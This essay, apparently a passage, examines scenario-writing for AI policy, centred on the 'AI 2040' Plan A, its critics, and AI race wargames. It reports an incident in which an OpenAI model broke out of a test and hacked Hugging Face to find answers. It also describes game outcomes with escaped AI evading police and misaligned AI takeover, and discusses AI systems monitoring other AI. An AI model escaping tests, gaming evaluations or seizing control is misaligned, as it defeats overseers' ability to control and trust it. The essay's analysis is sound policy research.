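- Some rest on a bad analogy. Retraining may have helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but AGI could also do the jobs they retrained for.
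- Some stop too early. A plan to beat China to AGI should include what the United States would do with a one-year lead, such as sabotage China's projects, sell it the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth.
- Some assume that people won't follow their incentives. Countries that would otherwise be racing will probably look for ways out of an agreement to slow down.

One reader objected that governments often don't pursue their interests consistently, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. The group allows for ignorance and coordination failures, but wants the writer to state them. This is a reasonable reply, though it relies heavily on the writer's judgement of which leaders will behave irrationally and when.

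### One story or many futures

Scenario scrutiny takes a plan that somebody already favours and follows it through one future in detail to find where it fails. Scenario planners instead start with several futures and look for policies that suit them. For example, Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop in Washington where 46 leaders from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations mapped two very different futures and worked backwards to actions worth taking in 2026 whichever one came.

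The difference between a story and a grid matters most for timing, because a story has dates, which make timing problems much harder to miss. In a grid like the Centre for Future Generations', a binding agreement is either present or absent, so an analyst can fill in every cell without noticing that inspectors need equipment that takes a year to build.

A plan that works in one story has been tested against only one possible future. The AI Futures Project compares its test to requiring construction firms to submit a blueprint and a cost estimate with their bids. A firm without a blueprint shouldn't get the contract, but having one isn't enough to win it.

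### From AI 2027 to AI 2040

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. It describes a race between OpenBrain and its Chinese rival that leads to human extinction in one ending and an irreversible concentration of power in the other. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates back a little, and in July 2026 his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. He thought events were otherwise roughly following the story, though the government was more willing to restrain AI companies than he had expected and AI systems were behaving somewhat worse. Nothing in the story's version of 2026 was as bad as the real incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face to look for the answers.

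In July 2026 the group published a recommendation in the same form. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls its proposal Plan A and describes it as the "least bad plan" the group knows. Without intervention, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in this story. An American president who takes office in 2029 has five options:

- Plan D: let the companies race.
- Plan C: slow down by a few months, which uses up some of the American lead over China.
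- Plan B: do the same, but sabotage Chinese AI to gain more time.
- Plan S: shut down frontier development, much as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's halt.
- Plan A: make a deal with China to develop AI slowly and in the open.

Plan A has four principles. The first is to buy time by banning the rapid cycles in which AI improves AI. The second is total research transparency, under which companies publish how they train their models, though not the finished models or their customers' data. The third is to let other companies and countries catch up, so nobody has a monopoly. The fourth is to make progress reversible. If the deal collapses, governments destroy the data centres built under it, so a new race starts with roughly the computing power of the old one.

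| Years | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| **2027–28** | AI improves steadily and becomes the main subject of the presidential election |
| **2029** | The United States and China declare their chips and stop new training for about six months while they set up inspections |
| **Early 2030s** | Training resumes in monitored data centres, under a limit on capability that both countries raise together |
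| **2033–35** | Every American gets a "citizen's dividend", which grows from $25,000 to $1.6 million a year |
| **Mid-2030s** | Development pauses at the level of the best human experts, and soon only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs |
| **Late 2030s** | Vast numbers of these AI systems work on alignment, while AI from other companies and countries watches them |
| **2040** | Governments give AI they have come to trust the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

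Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the plan continues AI development during those years instead of halting it. Arms-control treaties rarely last. The START agreements between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The group also expects governments to find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the world has about that long to make AI safe. A fifty-year halt would probably outlast the treaty and give a secret project enough time to gain that advantage.

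The plan depends on the large assumption that America makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it realistically would. China accepts the deal because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The assumption about America is odd for a group that tells other people to follow incentives. It is defensible in a recommendation, because advice has to be addressed to someone who might take it, but it means the story can't show whether an American president would follow the advice.

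The AI Futures Project puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe. He thinks the plan would most likely fail because regulators wrongly approved a dangerous system, probably early on. He would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, since China would take the offer more seriously and the benefits would begin sooner. He credits this change mainly to feedback from readers, so a year of writing the story had not been enough to prompt it.

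### A faster explosion if the deal fails

The most detailed criticism of Plan A uses the AI Futures Project's own method, scenario scrutiny. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that Plan A pauses software improvements while the world keeps building data centres. If the deal then collapsed, a company could use the extra computing power for the rapid self-improvement that the deal was meant to prevent.

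The AI Futures Project estimates that computing power will grow about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes AI self-improvement about five times faster. Self-improvement would therefore be 25 (5²) times faster by 2033 and 625 (5⁴) times faster by 2040. A process that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

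Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other's forces could easily attack them. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them permission to continue. But Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace as long as nobody attacks, whereas under Plan A a government that catches its rival cheating has to start the destruction, knowing that it will lose its own data centres too. The two governments would also have to destroy factories and robots to prevent the cheat from quickly rebuilding, which would wreck most of their economies.

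China would have another reason to hesitate. Under the deal it would have about half as much computing power as the United States. After the destruction each side would be left with older chips in storage, and China would have only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. If the United States cheated, a Chinese leader who followed his incentives might well prefer to race.

Davidson leans towards the reverse approach, in which governments freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. They could add chips later if this went badly, whereas nobody would want to demolish data centres worth trillions of dollars. But bigger models that reason in readable text are probably easier to oversee than small, efficient ones that don't, and software leaks more easily to secret projects. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the group concedes that a version based on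 limiting chips would be easier to enforce, and invites somebody to write it.

How much this objection matters depends on what would happen without the deal. If uncontrolled AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster explosion can't make things much worse. If the risk were only 10 per cent, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid. Davidson still thinks the plan's basic logic is sound.

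### Politics and economics

Other critics doubt that the people in the story behave realistically. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Chinese leaders might resist a deal that opened their research to foreigners, because they want more than to avoid falling behind. They regard technological self-reliance as essential to the Party's security and AI as a way to strengthen the state. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economics weak even if the technology develops as described, and wonders how many of the recommendations depend on the economics.

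Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects many more reactions. One reader couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that Canada is easy for America to attack. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people who worked with AI on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and press on. But he thinks trying it might produce enough alarming evidence to make leaders switch to a full shutdown. The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects the premise that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and readers who agree with him have little reason to care whether the rest of the story is consistent.

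Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objects to the story format as well as the plan. He argues that a story locks readers into its assumptions, mixes predictions with recommendations, and seems coherent because it is so detailed. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group replies that coherence is hard to fake. Its writers often had to drop ideas they liked that conflicted with other parts of the story. They admit that they should have separated predictions from recommendations more clearly, but consider ordinary policy papers worse, since most avoid any real claim about the future.

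Writing a long story does remove contradictions, but a consistent story can still rest on a false premise. If robots turn out to be much harder to build than expected, the dividend, the job losses and the special zones for robot factories would all change together, so checking them against one another would not reveal the mistake.

### Stories from role-playing games

A writer who invents every character's moves tends to make them convenient. In a role-playing exercise, different people play the governments and companies, and each player looks after their own side's interests. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of people who spent four years running 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures. In the games, races between developers repeatedly made the world less stable, cooperation between countries was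 crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile.

These findings come from the facilitators' observations, not a controlled comparison. The game was also built to persuade. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge research centre where the game began, its purposes include making radically transformative AI "feel more plausible" to officials and teaching them lessons from research on AI governance. Players who finish a game convinced that races are dangerous may have discovered this for themselves or absorbed it from the game's design.

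The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises of its own. Most start a few months before AI can automate AI research, and six or seven turns cover roughly a year. Players usually race, put AI in charge of more and more to get ahead, and finish with systems capable of easily taking over. Leaders often change course suddenly after an incident such as an AI escaping, but usually too late. In one game, AI systems at several companies warned that they couldn't safely align their successors, and the human executives told them to go faster.

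Kokotajlo acknowledges that some of the games were research for "AI 2027", which helps explain the resemblance. The games also can't show how likely a takeover is, because the person playing the AI decides whether it is aligned. They are better evidence about the other players, who keep racing without knowing whether the AI is aligned.

Three or four games ran out of time before anyone learned how they would end. By then, an international agreement had shut down most data centres, one or both superpowers were running a secret project on smuggled chips, and an escaped AI was moving between laptops to avoid the police. Few people would think to put this situation in a grid, but a planner could start from it and ask who would be responsible for finding the laptops.

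About ten other games began with the United States and China interested in something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but they skipped what may be the hardest step. In roughly two of them, the countries cut the computing power for AI development without making research transparent. Alignment progressed slowly, a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, alignment succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

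RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises are less useful for testing a long plan, because participants give advice at a single moment and don't play out the moves that follow. Cost can also limit the use of wargames. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a typical government wargame costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars and calls such games opaque. It describes them as useful for showing trade-offs and rare disasters, but not for prediction.

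Software could play the parts more cheaply, but its moves might only sound right. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies that simulated people with AI agents, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone. They prefer to build each actor from dated records of its past behaviour. A human writer can do the same on a small scale. For instance, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, China responded with controls of its own. A writer who has China accept a similar measure without retaliating would need to explain what has changed.

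### Vivid stories and their readers

If each of ten steps in a story has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance. People tend to miss this because they judge events that are easy to imagine as more probable, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, compares parts of that story to a thriller. Details that keep people reading, such as a troubled president who suspects that his AI is flattering him, also make the story feel more real without making it more likely.

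The opposite mistake is to reject a plan because its story contains unlikely events. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the readers Mowshowitz quotes, first thought Plan A needed too many improbable things to go right, then realised he was blaming the plan for the difficulty of the problem. Whichever future happens will include many events that looked unlikely beforehand. A fair test would compare Plan A's chance of success with a rival plan's.

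The AI Futures Project says that anchoring on one story is perhaps the biggest risk of its method, and recommends writing many stories with different starting points. It wrote short ones for the plans it rejects, and branches in which Plan A fails. Even so, a reader of the announcement noticed that the US government never simply takes over the AI companies in these stories, although this is one of the best-known strategies. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* praises the plan but suggests it could say more about what happens if AI improves more slowly than the authors expect.

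A forecast can also change what it predicts. JD Vance, the US vice president, has reportedly read "AI 2027". A leader who reads that China and America are bound to race may decide to start early, and so make the prediction come true. Mowshowitz reports that Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A, objected to the emphasis on a race with China. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, says that people in Washington already think in those terms, and Mowshowitz predicts that most readers would dismiss a story without the race as unrealistic. They are probably right, but a popular story can still strengthen an assumption that was already common.

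A warning can also prevent what it describes. If officials restrain AI companies because "AI 2027" frightened them, the forecast will look wrong because the warning worked. Either way, its accuracy becomes a poor measure of its value. Ngo also wanted the plan to omit the dates that come after the deal, since many people will remember only that it recommends handing power to AI by 2040. Mowshowitz answered that critics would then have complained about the lack of dates. The plan could have kept the dates in its text and left 2040 out of its title.

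A detailed story is more useful than a grid when a plan depends on the order of events or on how a few powerful rivals respond to one another. The AI Futures Project learned from writing one that verification had to come before a treaty, and Davidson needed only a short one to cast doubt on the threat to destroy data centres. A grid is better for testing whether a policy still works if AI stalls, spreads or stays with one company, because no single story can include all three. An official with a week could choose two or three very different futures from a grid, write a page about the policy in each, and have a colleague who dislikes the policy play the rival.
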